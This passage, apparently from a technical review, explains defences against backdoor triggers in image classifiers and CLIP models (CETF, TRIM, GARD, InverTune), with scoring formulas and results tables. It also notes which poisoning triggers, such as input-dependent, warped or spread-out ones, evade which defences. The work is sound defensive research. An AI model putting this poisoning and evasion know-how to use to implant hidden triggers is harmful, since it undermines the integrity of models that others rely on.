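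The pasting test still depends on cutting out the right region. *Evolutionary Trigger Detection and Lightweight Model Repair Based Backdoor Defense* (2024) describes CETF, a system that uses Grad-CAM only to choose a rough area, then searches that area for the smallest rectangle that controls the label.

The search starts with 40 random rectangles, each described by its position, height and width. To improve a rectangle u, CETF adds part of the difference between two others:

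v = u + 0.3(u₁ − u₂)

It mixes the numbers in v with those in u to make a new rectangle, and keeps whichever of the old and new rectangles scores higher on

score = 1000 × flag + 1000 × flips − s²/S

*Flag* is 1 if painting over the rectangle changes the model's label, and 0 otherwise. *Flips* is the share of ten clean images that receive the suspicious picture's label when CETF pastes the rectangle onto them. The last term penalises large rectangles; *s* is the rectangle's area and *S* is the picture's.

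Suppose a 40 × 40 rectangle on a 160 × 160 picture contains the trigger, and both tests succeed completely. The penalty is 1,600² / 25,600 = 100, so the score is 1,900. An 80 × 80 rectangle around the same trigger would score only 400, which pushes the search towards the smaller one. The penalty is much weaker on small pictures. On a 32 × 32 traffic sign, a rectangle covering half the picture loses only 256 points.

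The search runs for at most 100 rounds. CETF then pastes the best rectangle onto clean images at its original coordinates and reports a trigger if the classifier's prediction changes to the suspicious label for most of the images.

The researchers tested CETF on a face-recognition model whose trigger, a round British flag, appeared at a random position in each picture. They compared it with Februus, which removes the regions Grad-CAM marks, and with Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs the trigger. NEO cuts out random blocks and pastes them onto other pictures, and STRIP blends the suspicious picture with others to see whether its label stays the same.

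| Defence | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.39% | 93.30% |
| CETF | 0.72% | 93.10% |
| Februus | 3.48% | 75.56% |
| Neural Cleanse | 6.49% | 92.04% |
| NEO | 7.21% | 72.11% |
| STRIP | 15.55% | 89.10% |

CETF stopped nearly all the attacks with almost no loss of accuracy. Februus also stopped most of them, which means Grad-CAM could usually find the moving flag. But Februus damaged too many clean faces.

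The difference was larger when a picture contained several flags. Februus left attack success rates of 28.5% with two flags and 50.9% with three, because Grad-CAM did not always mark them all. CETF reduced both rates to zero. Painting over one of three flags might not change the picture's label, but pasting that flag onto other pictures can still change their labels, so the pasting part of the score would be enough to find it. When the trigger's width and height varied between 10 and 50 pixels, CETF left a success rate of 0.38% and Februus left 20.8%.

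These results support using a saliency map to narrow the search instead of relying on its outline, but they come from visible patches. The researchers used warped, blended and input-dependent triggers only to test methods for repairing the model. They made the poisoned images for those repairs themselves, so CETF did not have to find the triggers.

### A different pattern in each image

If a sample-specific trigger always appears in the same corner, counting salient positions should work as well as before. Clustering by shape should work if the salient regions have similar shapes, but may fail otherwise.

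The pasting test can find a trigger pattern only if the pattern works on other images. If an attacker has 50 stickers that each work on any picture, pasting reveals all 50, but it finds nothing if each pattern works only on its own picture. Abbasi and colleagues report that many older defences handle reusable patches but struggle with triggers that depend on the input. A list of known triggers may not help much either, since *Lilith* (Feng, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports high success rates for triggers that never appeared in training.

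Removing the suspicious region, as Februus does, can work even then. *Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) uses this approach in TRIM, a defence for someone who can send images to a model and receive labels but can't see inside it, so TRIM doesn't produce saliency maps.

TRIM uses a general-purpose segmentation model to divide the picture into regions and ignores any that cover more than 25% of it, since these are probably objects or background. It removes the remaining regions one at a time, fills each gap with plausible content and reclassifies the picture. If the label changes, TRIM marks the region as suspicious. It then removes all the marked regions from the original picture at once and classifies the result.

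TRIM also compares regions across pictures, but by appearance instead of position. A separate network turns each region into a list of numbers z, and TRIM measures the similarity of two regions as

similarity = exp(−γ‖z₁ − z₂‖²)

where γ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. If a new region has a similarity above 0.9 to one that TRIM has already examined, it can reuse the earlier verdict. A sticker that moves between pictures can therefore match its earlier copies. This store of past regions mainly saves time. After 1,000 pictures, TRIM had to fill in only 10% of candidate regions on CIFAR-10 and 28% on ImageNet-10, a set of larger photographs.

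On CIFAR-10, TRIM reduced the average success rate of five attacks from 97.94% to 3.77%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.89% to 85.83%. On ImageNet-10, the paper reports a reduction in average success rate from 78.45% to 5.06%. However, one of the five attacks, Dynamic, succeeded only 10.46% of the time on ImageNet-10 before any defence, about the rate of random guessing among ten classes. Without Dynamic, the ImageNet-10 averages are 95.5% before TRIM and 4.8% after, so TRIM did slightly better than the five-attack averages suggest.

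The input-aware attack on CIFAR-10, which uses a different pattern for each picture, was the hardest for TRIM to stop. TRIM reduced its success rate from 98.12% to 16.34%, compared with 47.3% under the shrink-and-pad defence, but the remaining rate was several times higher than for the other triggers. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy explain that such patterns rarely match stored ones and are harder to isolate as a region. The lack of matches should mostly slow TRIM down, since it can still test a new region directly, so the difficulty of isolating the pattern is probably the more important reason.

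Testing regions by removing them can also fail when an image contains two triggers and either one is enough to produce the target label. Removing one then leaves the label unchanged, so TRIM marks neither. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy acknowledge a version of this problem, in which a strong trigger hides a weaker one. In their test with two triggers, TRIM still reduced the attack's success rate from 91.56% to 3.45%, which is better than this reasoning would suggest. They don't report how often each trigger worked alone.

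Removing a region that isn't a trigger, such as a bird's head, might also change the label, and TRIM has no clean images from which to learn what is normal. Its false positive rate was between 2.9% and 6.2% in the four tests for which it was reported. The best method for filling gaps in large images takes 5.87 seconds per reconstruction, compared with 0.02 seconds for a simpler method.

### Triggers with no location

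Some triggers have no specific location because they change the whole image. An attacker can blend in a faint pattern, warp the image slightly or apply a colour filter.

A blended pattern keeps the same coordinates in every image, so its strongest parts might form a common region. But if the model uses the entire pattern, the relevance may be too spread out to notice. Relevance spread evenly over a 32 × 32 image gives each pixel about 0.1% of the total, compared with 11% per pixel for a 3 × 3 trigger. A warp is even harder to detect because it changes little in a plain sky and much more along the edges of objects, so the salient regions would probably move with the objects.

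Clustering by shape has a similar problem, because relevance is spread out in clean pictures too. The pasting test would need to copy most of the picture, and SentiNet can already miss patches that cover more than 35% of it. Removing the region would leave nothing to classify.

There is little evidence that saliency maps can detect triggers that cover the whole image. NeuronInspect only narrowly detected the one whole-image pattern in its tests. Two other results seem relevant but don't show what happens when the pattern fills the image. The "Blended" attack in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* used a translucent 3 × 3 square, and the caption of TRIM's main results also gives the trigger size as 3 × 3 pixels.

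A trigger with no location can be harder to implant. Abad and colleagues also tested the sample-specific noise of Li and colleagues and WaNet, which warps the picture. With 2% of the training set poisoned, the noise succeeded at most 90% of the time and the warp at most 59%, compared with 99% for a visible square. With 0.5% poisoned, the maximum rates were 50% for the noise and 12% for the warp. These models started from pre-trained networks, and mostly only the last layers learned from the poisoned data. In the CETF experiments, WaNet succeeded 99.67% of the time on traffic signs, so an attacker with more control over training may not have this difficulty.

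A defence that assumes a local trigger can also pick the wrong target class with high confidence. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) show this in *GARD* with InverTune, which uses a small optimised patch to identify the target class before repairing the model. They planted two backdoors targeting "banana", one with a patch trigger and one with a trigger spread over the whole picture. InverTune correctly chose "banana" for the patch trigger, where it made up 76% of the model's answers, but chose "screen" for the spread-out trigger, where it made up 73%.

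The repair then failed, leaving an attack success rate of 72.62%. When the researchers gave InverTune the correct class and changed nothing else, the rate fell to 3.45%, so the wrong assumption about the trigger's extent caused most of the failure.

### A probe in the centre for a trigger in the corner

GARD repairs backdoored CLIP models without finding the trigger or the target class. CLIP turns pictures and written descriptions into lists of numbers, called representations, and matches each picture to the description with the most similar representation. A backdoor moves the representation of a triggered picture towards that of the attacker's chosen description.

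GARD uses gradients but no saliency maps. It asks how far a small change to a clean picture can move the picture's representation. For a local probe, it pastes a square patch p onto picture x and adjusts the patch to maximise

1 − cos(f(x with p), f(x))

where f gives the representation and cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two representations point in the same direction. For a global probe, it changes every pixel by a small amount instead. Neither calculation uses the trigger or the target class.

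In a preliminary experiment, Wang and colleagues applied both probes to 256 clean pictures, none from the target class, "mushroom". One backdoored model responded to a 16 × 16 patch in the bottom right corner. The local probe, a 32 × 32 patch in the centre, didn't overlap it. The table shows how much each probe raised the average probability of "mushroom" compared with a random starting pattern, and how that increase ranked among the 1,000 classes.

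| Trigger | Probe | Increase in percentage points | Rank of target class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch in the corner | Local, in the centre | 3.43 | 1 |
| Patch in the corner | Global | 0.11 | 147 |
| Spread over the image | Local, in the centre | 0.03 | 218 |
| Spread over the image | Global | 30.61 | 1 |

The probe had to match the trigger's extent, but not its position. This is compatible with the finding that a shift of a few pixels can break a backdoor, because GARD searches for a new pattern in the centre instead of moving the old one there. The increase of 3.43 points is also far smaller than the effect of the real trigger, which worked 99.94% of the time. The backdoor had made the model slightly sensitive elsewhere in the picture, and the search found that weakness.

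The network's design may have helped. This version of CLIP divides a 224 × 224 pixel image into patches of 32 × 32 pixels, and the central probe fills exactly one of them. The network first processes every patch with the same weights, so a pattern that matters in one patch might well matter in another. Wang and colleagues did not repeat this preliminary experiment on a convolutional network or report results for a clean model. Some class would rank first in a clean model too, so a defender couldn't tell from the ranking alone whether the model has a backdoor.

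GARD uses the probes for repair instead. It repeatedly finds the local and global changes that alter the model's representations most, then trains the model to give the changed images their original representations. It also trains the model to keep matching clean images to their descriptions. The local probe stays in the centre of the image throughout.

Wang and colleagues tested six attacks on two versions of CLIP, a transformer and a convolutional network. Before the repair, attack success rates ranged from 84.71% to 99.94%. Afterwards, all twelve were below 1%. Clean accuracy fell by up to 2.5 percentage points on the transformer and 6.2 on the convolutional network, but rose in two of the twelve cases.

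Both probes were necessary. The corner patch still worked 99.84% of the time without the local probe, and the spread-out trigger still worked 36.63% of the time without the global one. A 16 × 16 local probe, the same size as the trigger, left a success rate of 6.64%, while probes at least 24 pixels wide reduced it to below 1%. These are strong results against triggers whose position the defender doesn't know, although every patch stayed in the bottom right corner.

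The repair also depends on having enough clean pictures. With 20,000, GARD reduced the spread-out trigger's success rate to 0.63%, but with 1,000 the rate was still 87.59%. Even one or two poisoned pictures among them weaken the repair. Adding one to the 20,000 raised the corner patch's success rate after repair from 0.82% to 19.03%, and adding two raised it to 68.68%.
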